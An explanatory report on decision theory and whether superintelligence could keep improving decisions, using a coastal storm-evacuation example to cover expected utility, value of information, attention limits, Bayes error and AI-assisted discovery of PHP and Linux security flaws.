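# How much better decisions can become, and whether intelligence can grow without limit

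## What a good decision is and how a limit on it is measured

Decision-making is the process by which a person, an organisation or a machine chooses one of several possible courses of action. Economists, statisticians and philosophers use decision theory to study how a decider with given aims and incomplete knowledge ought to choose. Some of the theory's central ideas go back to the 1700s. A newer question is whether decisions could keep getting better as deciders grow more capable, or whether there is a limit that no reasoner could pass.

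The question matters more now that AI companies are trying to build superintelligence, meaning systems that far exceed people, including large groups of experts, at almost all cognitive tasks. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) doubt that such a system would outdo people by a wide margin at nearly everything, mainly because in chaotic systems tiny measurement errors grow until they make the forecast useless. They also list some reasons for the opposite view, which many people take for granted. It would be a suspicious coincidence if humans were close to the highest possible intelligence, machines already beat people at some tasks, and Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote in 1814 that an intellect which knew every force and every position in nature could calculate the whole future. Whether Heninger and Johnson are right may well differ from task to task. To check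 any one task, we need a way to score decisions and a way to determine the highest possible score.

### Expected utility

Decisions are usually scored by expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* breaks a decision into acts (called options in this report), states and outcomes. Options are what the decider can do, and states are the ways the world might be, which the decider cannot control. Each pairing of an option with a state leads to an outcome.

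Suppose a mayor must decide whether to evacuate a coastal town before a storm that has a 0.2 probability of hitting it. Evacuating costs 10 and prevents all harm. If everyone stays, the town loses 100 if the storm hits and nothing if it misses.

A utility is a number for how much the decider values an outcome. To find the expected utility of an option, multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability given that option, then add up the products:

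EU(option) = Σ P(outcome | option) × U(outcome)

No outcome in the storm example is better than "no loss", so it is easier to count costs and look for the lowest. Staying costs 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 0 = 20 on average. Evacuating costs 10 whatever the weather does. With nothing to go on but the 0.2, then, the best policy is to evacuate every time, at an expected cost of 10. The balance tips at a probability of 0.1, below which the mayor should stay. (Philosophers disagree about how to read "given that option" when the choice is itself evidence about the state. The storm's path does not depend on who has left town, so the dispute makes no difference here.)

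The sizes of the numbers matter as well as their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows this with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Suppose the walker values staying dry with an umbrella at 5, getting wet at 0, and staying dry with free hands at 10. Taking the umbrella then scores 5 and leaving it scores 4. If the three values are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes rank in the same order, but taking the umbrella scores 4 and leaving it scores 4.4, so leaving it is now the better choice. The storm example also depends on an unprotected hit being ten times as bad as an evacuation, not merely worse.

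The 10 and the 100 stand for how bad the mayor considers each loss, not simply for sums of money, so they already account for how much a given sum matters to the person losing it. Daniel Bernoulli pointed out in 1738 that a rich man might sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of winning 20,000, while a pauper would be foolish to, because the same money is worth more to someone who has little.

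Expected utility also needs probabilities that somebody has reason to trust, and sometimes there are none. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, describe two rules that don't need them. Maximin picks the option whose worst result is least bad. An option's regret in a given state is how far it falls short of the best option for that state, and minimax regret picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. For the storm, both rules agree with expected utility and favour evacuation. If the chance of a storm falls to 0.05, staying loses only 5 on average and has the higher expected utility, but the other two rules still favour evacuation because they ignore the probability. Dominitz and Manski think decision theory gives no reason to call any of these rules more intelligent than the others. Where the probabilities are sound, though,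 expected utility is the natural score because it is the one that tracks average results.

### Good decisions and lucky ones

A mayor who evacuates every season decides better than a mayor in the next town who never does, because evacuating costs 10 a season and staying put has an expected cost of 20. But the first mayor will look foolish most of the time, since no storm comes in four seasons out of five and the second mayor saves 10 in each of them. If the seasons are independent, the second mayor has about one chance in nine of going ten seasons without a hit.

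Judging a decision by how it turned out is a recognised error. The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026), a guide that draws on the experience of transport officials, describes it as a cognitive bias, "outcome bias", and notes that poker players disparagingly call it "resulting". A good poker player weighs the chance of winning against the size of the pot, but the guide wrongly equates the right play with the one most likely to win, even if the chance is only 51 per cent. By that test the mayor should stay, because staying turns out best 80 per cent of the time. Staying is wrong because of the size of the loss in the other 20 per cent.

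Some of the management writers the guide cites call outcomes irrelevant to the quality of a decision, which is true, or nearly true, of a single outcome but false of a long record. The Decision Education Foundation's *Defining Decision Quality* notes that a sound choice can turn out badly, but that people who keep choosing well can expect to do better on average. After fifty seasons, the two mayors' accounts would almost certainly show who had the better policy.

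Decision quality is how well a decision serves the decider's aims, judged by its expected results given what the decider could have known at the time. This is stricter than judging by what the decider knew, so a mayor who didn't read a free and reliable forecast is judged as if she had. The National Academies' list of the marks of a good decision fits this definition fairly well. According to the list, the decider's beliefs should match the facts (the probabilities), and the decision should agree with the decider's values (the utilities). The decision should also be practical, which means checking what each option would really achieve, since ordering an evacuation does not evacuate residents who will ignore the order. Finally, the decider should be ready to change course when new information arrives.

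### Four stages of a decision

The calculation above starts late in the decision process. Before anyone can multiply 0.2 by 100, somebody has to notice that there may be a storm, work out what the signs mean and put numbers on the danger. It helps to divide the process into four stages.

- **Attention:** the decider settles what to look at and think about. Someone at the town hall reads the weather bulletin instead of the parking budget.
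- **Diagnosis:** the decider works out what is the case and what caused it. The barometer is falling because a storm is forming offshore, and the instrument is not faulty.
- **Risk appraisal:** the decider judges what may happen and how likely it is. The storm has a 0.2 chance of hitting, and a hit would cost 100.
- **Choice:** the decider finds, compares and picks options.

The best-known division of this kind comes from Herbert Simon, who won the 1978 Nobel prize in economics. According to a summary by the bank UBS, his book *The New Science of Management Decision* (1960) divides decision-making into three stages: intelligence, design and choice. "Intelligence" here means gathering information and defining the problem, not cleverness. Decision-makers then generate possible solutions and test them for feasibility, cost and risk in the design stage, and select one in the choice stage. Pomerol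 and Adam (2008), in *Understanding the Legacy of Herbert Simon to Decision Support Systems*, list a fourth stage, review, in which decision-makers look back at what happened.

The two schemes cover much the same activities but divide them differently. Simon's "intelligence" includes both attention and diagnosis, which this report separates because lack of time limits attention and lack of evidence limits diagnosis. Simon makes risk appraisal part of design, but it is separate here because its limits depend on how predictable the world is. The other part of design, thinking of possible actions, falls under choice. Review is not a separate stage, because a decider uses what they learned from the last storm to diagnose and appraise the next one. As in Simon's scheme, the stages are not a strict sequence, and in practice people go back and forth between them.

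### What a forecast is worth

Improving the mayor's risk appraisal means getting a better forecast. Suppose the town installs an alarm that sounds before 90 per cent of storms and on 10 per cent of the occasions when no storm is coming. When the alarm sounds, the chance of a storm is 0.18 / 0.26, or about 69 per cent. When it doesn't, the chance is 0.02 / 0.74, or a little under 3 per cent. Because these figures are well above and well below the tipping point of 10 per cent, the mayor should evacuate when the alarm sounds and otherwise stay. The table compares the expected cost of this policy with that of the alternatives, and breaks down each total by source.

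| Policy | Evacuating before a real storm | Storms that hit an occupied town | Needless evacuations | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Always evacuate | 2 | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| Follow an alarm with 90% detection, 10% false alarms | 1.8 | 2 | 0.8 | 4.6 |
| Follow an alarm with 99% detection, 1% false alarms | 1.98 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 2.26 |
| Perfect foresight | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

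Even with perfect foresight, the mayor would still pay 2 on average, because a storm comes a fifth of the time and each evacuation costs 10.

The *value of perfect information* is the expected gain from learning the true state before choosing from a fixed set of options. It is the difference between the best policy without a forecast and the best policy with perfect foresight, which here is 10 − 2 = 8. No forecasting service can be worth more than 8 a season to this town. The first alarm is worth 5.4, about two thirds of the maximum, and the second is worth 7.74.

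A forecast can also be worth nothing. Suppose the alarm missed 35 per cent of storms and gave a false alarm in 35 per cent of cases without a storm. The chance of a storm after silence would then be nearly 12 per cent, which is above the tipping point, so the mayor should evacuate whether or not the alarm sounds. This illustrates a general result that the mathematician I. J. Good proved in 1967. In expectation, free information never makes a decision worse, and it makes the decision better only if there is some chance that it will change what the decider does. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the decider is sure to revise beliefs correctly in light of the information. Pettigrew (2024) discusses the theorem at book length in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* and extends it to theories of choice other than expected utility.

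### Ceilings, diminishing returns and headroom

A *ceiling* is a level of performance that no reasoner can pass, given stated information, options and resources. The storm example counts costs, so its ceilings are the lowest reachable costs. For a mayor with perfect foresight, the lowest reachable cost is 2. For a mayor whose only evidence is the 90 per cent alarm, it is 4.6, and it would be the same for a superintelligence with only that alarm. The alarm gives one of two signals and the best response to each is obvious, so greater intelligence would not lower the cost. A claim about "the ceiling" on a task is therefore incomplete without a statement of what the decider knows and can do.

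*Diminishing returns* set in when each further improvement in ability brings a smaller gain in results, whether or not a ceiling exists. For example, a quantity that grows by one unit for every tenfold increase in effort has steeply diminishing returns but no ceiling, since enough effort will raise it above any given level.

The storm example has a ceiling, but whether it also has diminishing returns depends on how we measure ability. Let *e* be the alarm's error rate, the same for missed storms and for false alarms. As long as the alarm is good enough to be worth following, the expected cost is 2 + 26*e*. Each percentage point of error that the engineers remove saves 0.26, so on that scale returns are constant until they reach the ceiling at zero error. But engineers may find each *tenfold cut* in errors about as hard as the one before. If we measure ability by those cuts, returns diminish: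 going from 10 per cent to 1 per cent saves 2.34, going on to 0.1 per cent saves 0.234, and each further cut saves a tenth as much as the one before. People who dispute whether intelligence has diminishing returns can therefore agree about every fact and still reach different answers, if one of them measures ability in percentage points and the other in multiples.

*Headroom* is the distance between present performance and the ceiling. Heninger and Johnson point out that it can be small for two opposite reasons. Some tasks are so easy that people already do them almost perfectly. Their example is tic-tac-toe, where a careful child can force a draw against any opponent. Other tasks are so hard that nobody can do them well, which Heninger and Johnson call a "low ceiling".

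The coastal example illustrates both cases. A town with the 99 per cent alarm pays 2.26 when the minimum is 2, so its headroom is 0.26, and the mayor's job has become easy. Now suppose the best alarm anyone could build from the available evidence had an error rate of 25 per cent. The lowest reachable cost would be 8.5. A town with no alarm pays 10, so it is doing badly but has little headroom, because even the best possible forecaster could save it only 1.5. The gap between 10 and the ideal of 2 greatly overstates how much a better forecaster could help.

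It also matters whose performance we start from. There is more room to improve on a lone, unaided person than on a trained team with good software, and we can learn little about the second from a figure for the first. Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than "people acting with the help of AI".

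### Where the limits come from

Narayanan and Kapoor think that low ceilings are common. In a July 2025 talk, transcribed in the World Bank's *ABCDE 2025* (2025), Narayanan sorted the limits on human ability by their source. In chess the limit is *computational*, because people cannot search enough positions, and a machine that can will beat the world champion. But "most tasks aren't like chess", he writes in his slides for the talk, *AI as Normal Technology*. In medical research the limit is one of *knowledge*, because nobody yet has the answers and finding them requires trials on patients. Persuasive writing has an *intrinsic* limit, because prose can only be so persuasive, whoever or whatever writes it.

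Any of these limits could hold back the mayor's forecaster. If the town owns years of radar data but cannot process them before the storm arrives, the limit is computational, and a faster machine or a better method will lift it. If no one has put a weather buoy offshore, the limit is one of knowledge. Further analysis of the existing data will not replace the buoy's measurements, though it may show where to put a buoy. If nothing anyone could measure today settles which way the storm will turn, the limit is intrinsic, and neither faster computers nor more buoys will remove it.

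The division is useful because greater intelligence directly affects only the computational limits. The others lie at least partly outside the reasoner. In their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that many limits on the power of AI systems are external to the systems, so a system could not remove those limits just by improving its own design.

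Their examples are weaker than the division itself. Narayanan told the World Bank audience that an AI could become a superhuman medical researcher only if people let it experiment on thousands of patients without supervision, which he said they never will. This doesn't follow, because two research teams with the same budget and ethics board can differ greatly in how well they pick hypotheses and design trials. A system that chose much better could learn much more from the same number of supervised patients. Lack of knowledge is a real limit, but how quickly a researcher reduces it depends partly on skill.

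Intrinsic limits are the hardest to establish, because a pattern that nobody has found yet looks exactly like noise, which makes it easy to mistake a limit of knowledge for an intrinsic one. Narayanan and Kapoor write that many areas have a high "irreducible error", meaning error that comes from randomness in the thing itself. They believe that people already perform close to that limit in forecasting political events and in persuading others to act against their own interests. Both predictions can be tested. Here, *irreducible uncertainty* has a slightly wider meaning than their term and refers to the uncertainty that remains however well a decider uses the available evidence. It includes uncertainty due to the missing buoy as well as the storm that could truly go either way, and it shrinks when new evidence comes in.

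### How the stages hold one another back

So far the mayor has always known that there was a storm to worry about. Suppose that a fifth of the time nobody at the town hall notices the threat, and that on those occasions no one evacuates. The rest of the time the mayor has perfect foresight. The unnoticed threats cost 20 on average and the noticed ones cost 2, so the overall expected cost is

0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 2 = 5.6

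A mayor who appraises the risk perfectly, but only four times out of five, does worse than the 4.6 that an always attentive mayor achieves with the mediocre alarm.

The lapses also change which improvements are worth paying for. With the 99 per cent alarm and the same lapses of attention, the town's expected cost is about 5.81. Perfecting the alarm would save 0.21, and ending the lapses would save 3.55. Researchers who measured only forecasting skill would spend their money on better forecasts, which would do the town very little good.

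The Decision Education Foundation's *Decision Chain* teaches that a decision is only as strong as its weakest link. This is roughly right as a rule of thumb, but too strong if taken literally. Strengthening one link of a real chain achieves nothing while another is weaker, but in the town with lapses, replacing the 90 per cent alarm with the 99 per cent one still cuts the expected cost from 7.68 to 5.81. The lapses leave a cost of 4 that no forecast can remove, and they reduce the value of any forecast by a fifth, so perfect information is worth 6.4 to this town, compared with 8 to an attentive one.

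Failing to notice a threat is different from judging it unlikely. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, count someone as aware of a possibility if they could factor it into the decision without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. A mayor who gives the storm a 2 per cent chance is aware of it, even if that estimate is bad. An unaware mayor doesn't include a storm among the possible states. In every state this mayor considers, evacuating costs 10 and staying costs 0. That makes evacuation a *dominated option*, the decision theorists' term for an option that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. Nearly everyone agrees that a decider should discard dominated options, so the unaware mayor reasons correctly in deciding to stay.

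Dominitz and Manski describe this danger in general terms. A decider who considers too small a set of states will wrongly dismiss some options as dominated, while one who refuses to rule out any state will keep options that credible evidence should have eliminated. They define intelligence as the ability to draw up a realistic set of states, not as computing power, because a calculator is faster than a person without being more intelligent. The definition is debatable, but it identifies a step that must come before the expected utility formula can be applied and that faster arithmetic does not improve.

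### How a new option moves the ceiling

The value of perfect information is calculated for a fixed set of options, and adding a new option can help more than perfect foresight does. Suppose an engineer proposes a barrier that costs 1 and prevents all harm. A mayor who puts it up every season without a forecast pays 1, while a mayor with perfect foresight who can only evacuate pays 2.

The barrier also makes evacuation a dominated option, this time for good reason, because the barrier gives the same protection at a tenth of the cost whether or not a storm comes. If workers can put the barrier up after the forecast arrives, a mayor with perfect foresight will do so only before storms and pay 0.2 on average. The lowest reachable cost then falls from 2 to 0.2, and the value of perfect information from 8 to 0.8. If the barrier has to be in place before any forecast arrives, the lowest reachable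 cost is 1 and foresight is worth nothing.

Deciders can miss options just as they miss threats. Dominitz and Manski mention research in marketing and behavioural economics on "consideration sets", the options a person actually weighs out of all those available. Leaving options out can be sensible, because examining each one takes effort. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon objected to the "economic man" of traditional theory, who knows all the relevant facts and can calculate which available course of action is best. Real deciders have neither the knowledge nor the time. Even economic man, as Simon describes the figure, ranks the available alternatives and does not invent new ones, whereas the engineer had to think of the barrier before anyone could consider it.

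Adding new options has historically improved decisions a great deal. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that modern people differ little in biology from their distant ancestors but are vastly more able to change their surroundings, thanks to accumulated knowledge and tools. They use this to argue that we should worry about power, the ability to modify one's environment, rather than intelligence. But people had to invent those tools. If highly capable AI systems turn out to be good inventors, the same history suggests that their largest gains would come from adding options, and the value of perfect information does not limit those gains.

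This weakens one step in Heninger and Johnson's argument. They reason that intelligence becomes much less useful, though not useless, where reliable prediction and the planning that depends on it are impossible. The arithmetic of the alarm shows why this is right for a fixed list of options. But the town with the barrier does not need a forecast, so a proof that no one can forecast storms a month ahead does not limit how well the barrier works. Barriers are limited by the cost of materials, by physics, and by the time it takes to find good designs. Anyone who claims that a ceiling on decisions is low has to argue for these limits separately from the limits on prediction.

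## Attention: choosing what to look at

Herbert Simon argued that trying to fix oversights with more information can make them worse. A town hall that overlooks one storm in five might therefore miss more storms if it added bulletins, sensors and daily reports. In a 1971 essay, *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World*, Simon wrote that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", a line that Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) reprints with its context. Information uses up the attention of whoever receives it, much as rabbits use up lettuce, in Simon's comparison. Jonaityte and Warglien, in *Attention and Organizations*, quote his conclusion that organisations must ration attention among the many sources competing for it.

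Simon also argued that a new office or computer eases the demands on everyone else's attention only if it takes in more information than it passes on. A weather desk meets this condition if it reads forty bulletins and sends the mayor one line, but not if it forwards all forty with comments.

### How much a limited capacity can learn

The economist Christopher Sims, who shared the 2011 Nobel prize, modeled limited attention mathematically in *Implications of Rational Inattention* (2003). In his model, a decision-maker can look at anything but can take in only a limited amount of information in total. Sims measures this capacity in bits, the unit of Claude Shannon's information theory. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. *Rational inattention* means using the available capacity on the information that helps most and knowingly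 ignoring the rest.

For a quantity that follows the bell-shaped normal distribution, the theory gives an exact limit. If the variance (the average squared error of the best guess) is σ² before looking, then after taking in C bits

remaining variance ≥ σ² × 2^(−2C)

For a normal distribution, entropy, which is Shannon's measure of uncertainty, equals half the base-2 logarithm of the variance plus a constant. Taking in C bits can lower entropy by at most C bits on average, and lowering half the logarithm of the variance by C divides the variance by 2^(2C).

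Suppose the mayor wants to know how high the sea will rise, and the best guess has a typical error (standard deviation) of 80 centimetres.

| Bits spent | Share of variance left | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 80 cm |
| 1 | 25% | 40 cm |
| 2 | 6.25% | 20 cm |
| 5 | about 0.1% | 2.5 cm |

The first bit removes 75 per cent of the original variance, the second a further 19 per cent, and the fifth only 0.3 per cent. Variance is the right measure if the harm from an error grows with the square of the error. If harm grows in proportion to the error, the gains still shrink, from 40 centimetres for the first bit to 2.5 for the fifth. Either way, the gains fall towards zero as the mayor's estimate approaches the truth.

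Five bits is very little information, about enough to identify a randomly chosen letter of the alphabet. Anyone has enough attention to learn one number, but attention runs short because thousands of numbers might matter. The theory is most useful for dividing attention among them. Suppose the mayor also cares about the level of the river, where the typical error is 20 centimetres, and that errors about the river and the sea do equal harm. With two bits, the mayor should use both on the sea. The squared errors then add up to 800, compared with 1,700 if the mayor used one bit on each. The mayor should start dividing further bits between them only when the sea is as well known as the river. A mayor who uses both bits on the sea has therefore reached the ceiling for that capacity, despite learning nothing new about the river.

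The theory fits less well when there are many similar quantities. With five bits to divide among a hundred equally uncertain gauges, the formula recommends a twentieth of a bit for each. No real inspector could do this, because walking to a gauge takes the same time however briefly one looks at it. Sims's model counts the information a decider takes in but omits the effort of moving attention from one thing to another.

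### Deciding what to think about

Sims's decider knows beforehand how uncertain each quantity is and how much harm errors about it would do, so the decider can work out what to look at before looking at anything. A mayor with an unopened letter can't do this, because the letter may be a complaint about parking or a report that the sea wall has cracked, and the mayor has to give it some attention to find out which. Thinking raises the same difficulty, since an hour spent on analysis is gone whether it changes the decision or confirms it.

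The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald tackled this problem in *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991) by treating each piece of thinking as an action with a price. They called its worth the *value of computation*:

net value = expected utility of the choice after thinking − expected utility of the choice one would make now − cost of the delay

Thinking, like the free information in Good's theorem, has no value if it could not change the choice. But thinking takes time, so its net value can be negative, and a decision-maker should stop once no further step is worth the time it takes.

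Suppose the town already has the radar data it needs, and an analyst can turn the data into a forecast by working in three-hour sessions. Each session cuts the forecast's error rate tenfold. As the roads fill up, each hour of delay adds 1 to the cost of evacuating.

| Hours of analysis | Error rate of the forecast | Cost of an evacuation by then | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no forecast | 10 | 10 |
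| 3 | 10% | 13 | 5.38 |
| 6 | 1% | 16 | 3.50 |
| 9 | 0.1% | 19 | 3.83 |

The mayor should stop the analyst after six hours. Even a perfect forecast at the ninth hour would leave an expected cost of 3.80, so a third session cannot improve on stopping at six. This limit depends on the analyst's speed. An analyst who could do nine hours' work in a few minutes would bring the expected cost down to 2.03, close to the minimum of 2 possible with perfect foresight.

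The table assumes that the mayor knows what each session will achieve, but working that out also takes thought. So does deciding whether to work it out, and so on without end. This regress applies to a superintelligence as much as to a mayor, because any reasoner with finite time must at some level act without first working out whether to think more.

Russell and Wefald stopped the regress with shortcuts. Their programs evaluated one step of thinking at a time, as if they had to act right after it, and estimated its benefit from records of how much similar steps had changed their evaluations before. This estimate takes so little computation that deciding whether to make it would be a waste. A program they built this way beat a conventional search program at the board game Othello while examining about a tenth as many positions. But a program that values each step alone will study neither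 the radar data nor the tide tables if each is useless without the other.

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Devika Subramanian instead asked which of all the programs that could run on a given machine would do best in a given environment. That program does not have to justify its habits of attention while it runs, because its designer settled them beforehand. Checklists work in much the same way for pilots, who can follow them without deliberating in the air about where to look. On this approach, attention has a definite limit, which is the performance of the best program for the machine. A faster machine can have a higher limit. Finding the best program may be extremely hard, and the designer also has to stop searching at some point.

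### How far people are from the limit

Sims's theory predicts that a decision-maker with limited capacity will respond too weakly to the facts. When an observation is imprecise, the best estimate lies between what the person saw and what they expected. With a capacity of C bits, the estimate moves on average only 1 − 2^(−2C) times as far as the truth does. With one bit, a sea level 40 centimetres above normal raises the mayor's estimate by an average of 30 centimetres.

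In *Behavioral Attenuation*, a working paper of the US National Bureau of Economic Research, Enke, Graeber and colleagues (2024) used 31 online experiments to test whether people respond weakly when relevant facts change. Outside experts proposed 20 of the tasks, which made it harder for the researchers to pick only tasks that suited their hypothesis. About 8,200 participants made 89,000 decisions on subjects such as saving, effort, forecasting and voting. In each experiment, the researchers changed the main relevant fact from round to round, usually over eleven rounds, and measured how much people's decisions changed in response.

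Some of the tasks, such as deciding how much weight to give sources of differing reliability, had a correct answer, and in all of these participants' decisions moved less than they should have. The other tasks depended on personal preferences, so a weak response might have reflected taste rather than difficulty. To tell the two apart, the researchers asked participants how likely it was that they had failed to choose what was best for them. In 93 per cent of the experiments, the less sure people were, the less they responded. On average, responsiveness fell by a third as the likelihood they reported rose from zero to 50 per cent.

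People who hardly distinguish a 5 per cent risk from a 50 per cent risk may overreact to the first and underreact to the second. Enke and colleagues also found that people responded more sharply near points where the answer is obvious, such as a wage of zero, than further away. In several of the tasks, the correct responses formed a straight line, so preferences cannot explain why people's responses curved.

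These results put people far below a reasoner who has no trouble processing the facts. In the tasks with correct answers, a short computer program could respond perfectly. It is less clear whether people fell far below the best an unaided human mind could do, since a muted response may be the wisest one for somebody unsure how to calculate. Rewards ten times as large made no meaningful difference. This suggests that laziness wasn't the reason, because people who were merely saving effort should have tried harder for more money. They probably didn't know how to do better, and help with the calculation would probably do more for them than further facts. Professionals who face the same decision every day may do better than online volunteers meeting it for the first time.

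### Faults in plain sight

Researchers sometimes miss what matters even when they have had all the evidence for years. PHP is an open-source programming language, so anyone can read its code. *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026) puts the share of all websites that use it at nearly 70 per cent. On October 21, 2026, PHP's developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, both many years old. Under certain conditions, an attacker without a password could run their own programs on a website's server.

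The more fully documented flaw arises when a request runs out of allotted memory at the wrong moment. PHP could then leave internal data half-finished and later treat it as valid. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) recounts the flaw's history. In 2024 the security firm Quarkslab audited the code, and a developer repairing one of the problems it reported noticed the first signs of this one. The security team suspected that an attacker might exploit it but found no concrete way to do so, and gave priority to problems with clear consequences. The team also disagreed about the repair, because each version risked breaking something else, and work stalled and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation calls the delay a "structural failure" and blames the team's decision process and lack of resources.

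Then looking became easier. The foundation arranged a scan of the code with Anthropic's Claude Mythos early in 2026, and the security firm Calif began an audit on July 30. On August 11 a Calif researcher reported a way to exploit the flaw, and OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day. The security company Wiz followed with a report on August 24. According to *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026), Calif had worked with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Wiz had used that model along with Google's Gemini 4 Argon and a tool of its own. These reports showed how serious the problem was, and the foundation's security staff put it ahead of everything else.

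A person was the first to see the warning. The team put its few experts on the work that seemed most likely to produce results, as the value-of-computation approach recommends, but it greatly underestimated what further study of the memory problem would yield. People also helped choose the model's target. Constantin reports that Calif considered its knowledge of PHP's history more important than the choice of model, and warned that no model finds "all bugs" from simple prompts. The months of argument over repairs belong to the choice stage, but the failure to find an exploit helped prolong them. The PHP Foundation says work on a repair stalled partly because there was no known way to run an attacker's code, and the repair became urgent once researchers reported one.

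A search of Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, gives an idea of how much people have overlooked. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published in November 2026, describes a run in which an automated system confirmed 948 flaws in the Linux kernel and wrote patches for them. Each flaw would let somebody with limited access to a machine gain more control over it. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 a flaw. Techzine's *GPT-5.6 Sol discovered a wp2shell exploit in ten hours* reports a far cheaper search, in which a model found, for about $25, a way to take over sites running WordPress, the widely used publishing software. Programmers everywhere had been free to read both bodies of code, which suggests that, at least in software, there was a lot of room to improve at choosing what to look at.

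### When looking becomes cheap

When searching takes little effort, some other kind of attention soon runs short. By June 2026, OpenAI's *Daybreak* described defenders as overwhelmed by the number of flaws found, whereas finding them had once been the bottleneck. Daubois (2026), in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, writes that AI tools have made security reports much easier to write. Between July 1 and mid-October, the PHP team published 15 flaws and closed 106 reports that were mistaken, duplicates or impossible to reproduce, about seven for each flaw it published. Ruling out a crash that does not reproduce takes as long as confirming a real bug. By Simon's test, a model that writes reports for other people to check makes attention scarcer. The team's own use of models to group related reports and pick out those worth reading first makes it less scarce, but a person still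 makes every decision.

The code contained everything needed to find the PHP flaws. But however easy reading becomes, it cannot reveal facts that nobody recorded, such as the height of the waves where there is no buoy. Opponents also hide some facts deliberately.

An opponent who hides something at random can put a provable limit on the searcher's chance of finding it. If a smuggler picks one of 100 identical containers at random and the port has time to open five, the port has a 5 per cent chance of finding the package, whichever five it opens. A cleverer inspector does no better, because there is no pattern to discover. Intelligence can still help by changing the options, such as by inventing a scanner that makes opening containers unnecessary. It also helps against smugglers who only think they are choosing at random, since most people are bad at choosing randomly.

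Buyers can also learn from what a seller withholds. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that when a seller is known to have an inspection report and could show it for free, buyers should take silence to mean that the report is as bad as it could be. Sellers with the best reports show them, which lowers the average quality of the reports still hidden, so sellers with the next best reports show theirs too, and so on. The argument doesn't hold if a silent seller might have no report.

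Flooding works the other way round, by burying the fact among false leads. Say a team can check 100 reports, and it receives 100 genuine ones mixed with 900 fakes that look the same until checked. The team will find about 10 per cent of the genuine ones. If AI then cuts the effort of both checking and faking to a tenth, the team can check 1,000 reports but receives 9,000 fakes, and it finds 11 per cent. The team gains almost nothing because the outcome of this kind of contest depends on the effort needed to check a lead relative to the effort needed to invent one.

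Defenders can change that ratio. Daubois asks everyone who reports a flaw to reproduce it first, and says that reports are fastest to handle when they include the smallest script that triggers the problem. The team's useless reports seem to come from careless people and overconfident tools, but the same rule would hamper a deliberate flood, because a working demonstration is hard to fake and quick to run. Many important claims can't be tested this way. If a thousand contradictory messages arrive about whether the sea wall has cracked, the mayor can send somebody to look, but there is no similar way to check whether the next town will keep its promise to take in evacuees.

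## Diagnosis: working out what is the case

Even someone who looks in the right place may not be able to tell what is there. A port inspector who opens the right container sees the package, but a doctor who orders the right blood test gets a number. People with different diseases can have the same number, so someone who used such evidence perfectly would still make mistakes.

### The Bayes error

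The *Bayes error* is the error rate that remains when someone uses the evidence perfectly. A clinic might see two equally common infections, one viral and one bacterial, and have a single blood test to tell them apart. Scores average 50 for the viral infection and 60 for the bacterial one. In both groups they are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, so the two averages are one standard deviation apart.

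The most accurate rule is to name whichever infection is more common among patients with the score in question. The two bell curves cross halfway between the averages, so the doctor should call every score above 55 bacterial and every score below it viral. A viral patient gets the wrong label by scoring more than half a standard deviation above average, as about 31 per cent do. The same share of bacterial patients score too low. In general,

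maximum accuracy = Φ(d / 2)

where d is the number of standard deviations between the averages, and Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point z standard deviations above its mean.

| Distance between the averages | Maximum accuracy | Bayes error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 standard deviations | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 69% | 31% |
| 2 | 84% | 16% |
| 3 | 93% | 7% |
| 4 | 98% | 2% |

Among patients who score 57, about 55 per cent have the bacterial infection. A doctor who calls them all bacterial will be wrong about 45 per cent of them, and so will a superintelligence that sees only the score. To do better, it would need other evidence. Four different tests, each as informative as the first and with unrelated errors, would together separate the two groups of patients by two standard deviations, which raises the highest possible accuracy from 69 to 84 per cent. Running the first test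 four times may not help, because a patient who scores high due to naturally making a lot of some protein will score high every time.

As with the storm, the most likely answer is not always the one to act on. If missing a bacterial infection is nine times as bad as giving antibiotics to someone who doesn't need them, the doctor should treat anyone with more than a 10 per cent chance of having one, which corresponds to a score above about 33. If treating a patient counts as diagnosing a bacterial infection, the doctor is right only 52 per cent of the time, but the expected harm is about a third of what it would be with the cut-off at 55.

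Real clinics seldom know the two curves, so they can't calculate their Bayes error, but they can sometimes put limits on it. If any method achieves a 20 per cent error rate on a fair test, the Bayes error is no higher than that. Pairs of patients with identical records but different diseases put a lower limit on it, because anyone who sees only the records must be wrong about one patient in each pair. Detailed records are almost never identical, though, so it is much easier to show that the best possible accuracy is high than that it is low.

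### Missing answers

The doctors in this clinic know how scores are distributed and are unsure only about the individual patient. Often a decision-maker doesn't know the overall distribution either, and collecting more cases of the same kind won't reveal it. Econometricians call this an *identification problem*. Dominitz and Manski focus on a very common cause, missing data.

Say a regional government asks a random sample of 1,000 households whether they would leave if ordered to evacuate. Sixty per cent reply, and 55 per cent of those say yes. The share of all households that would say yes is

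true share = 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × m

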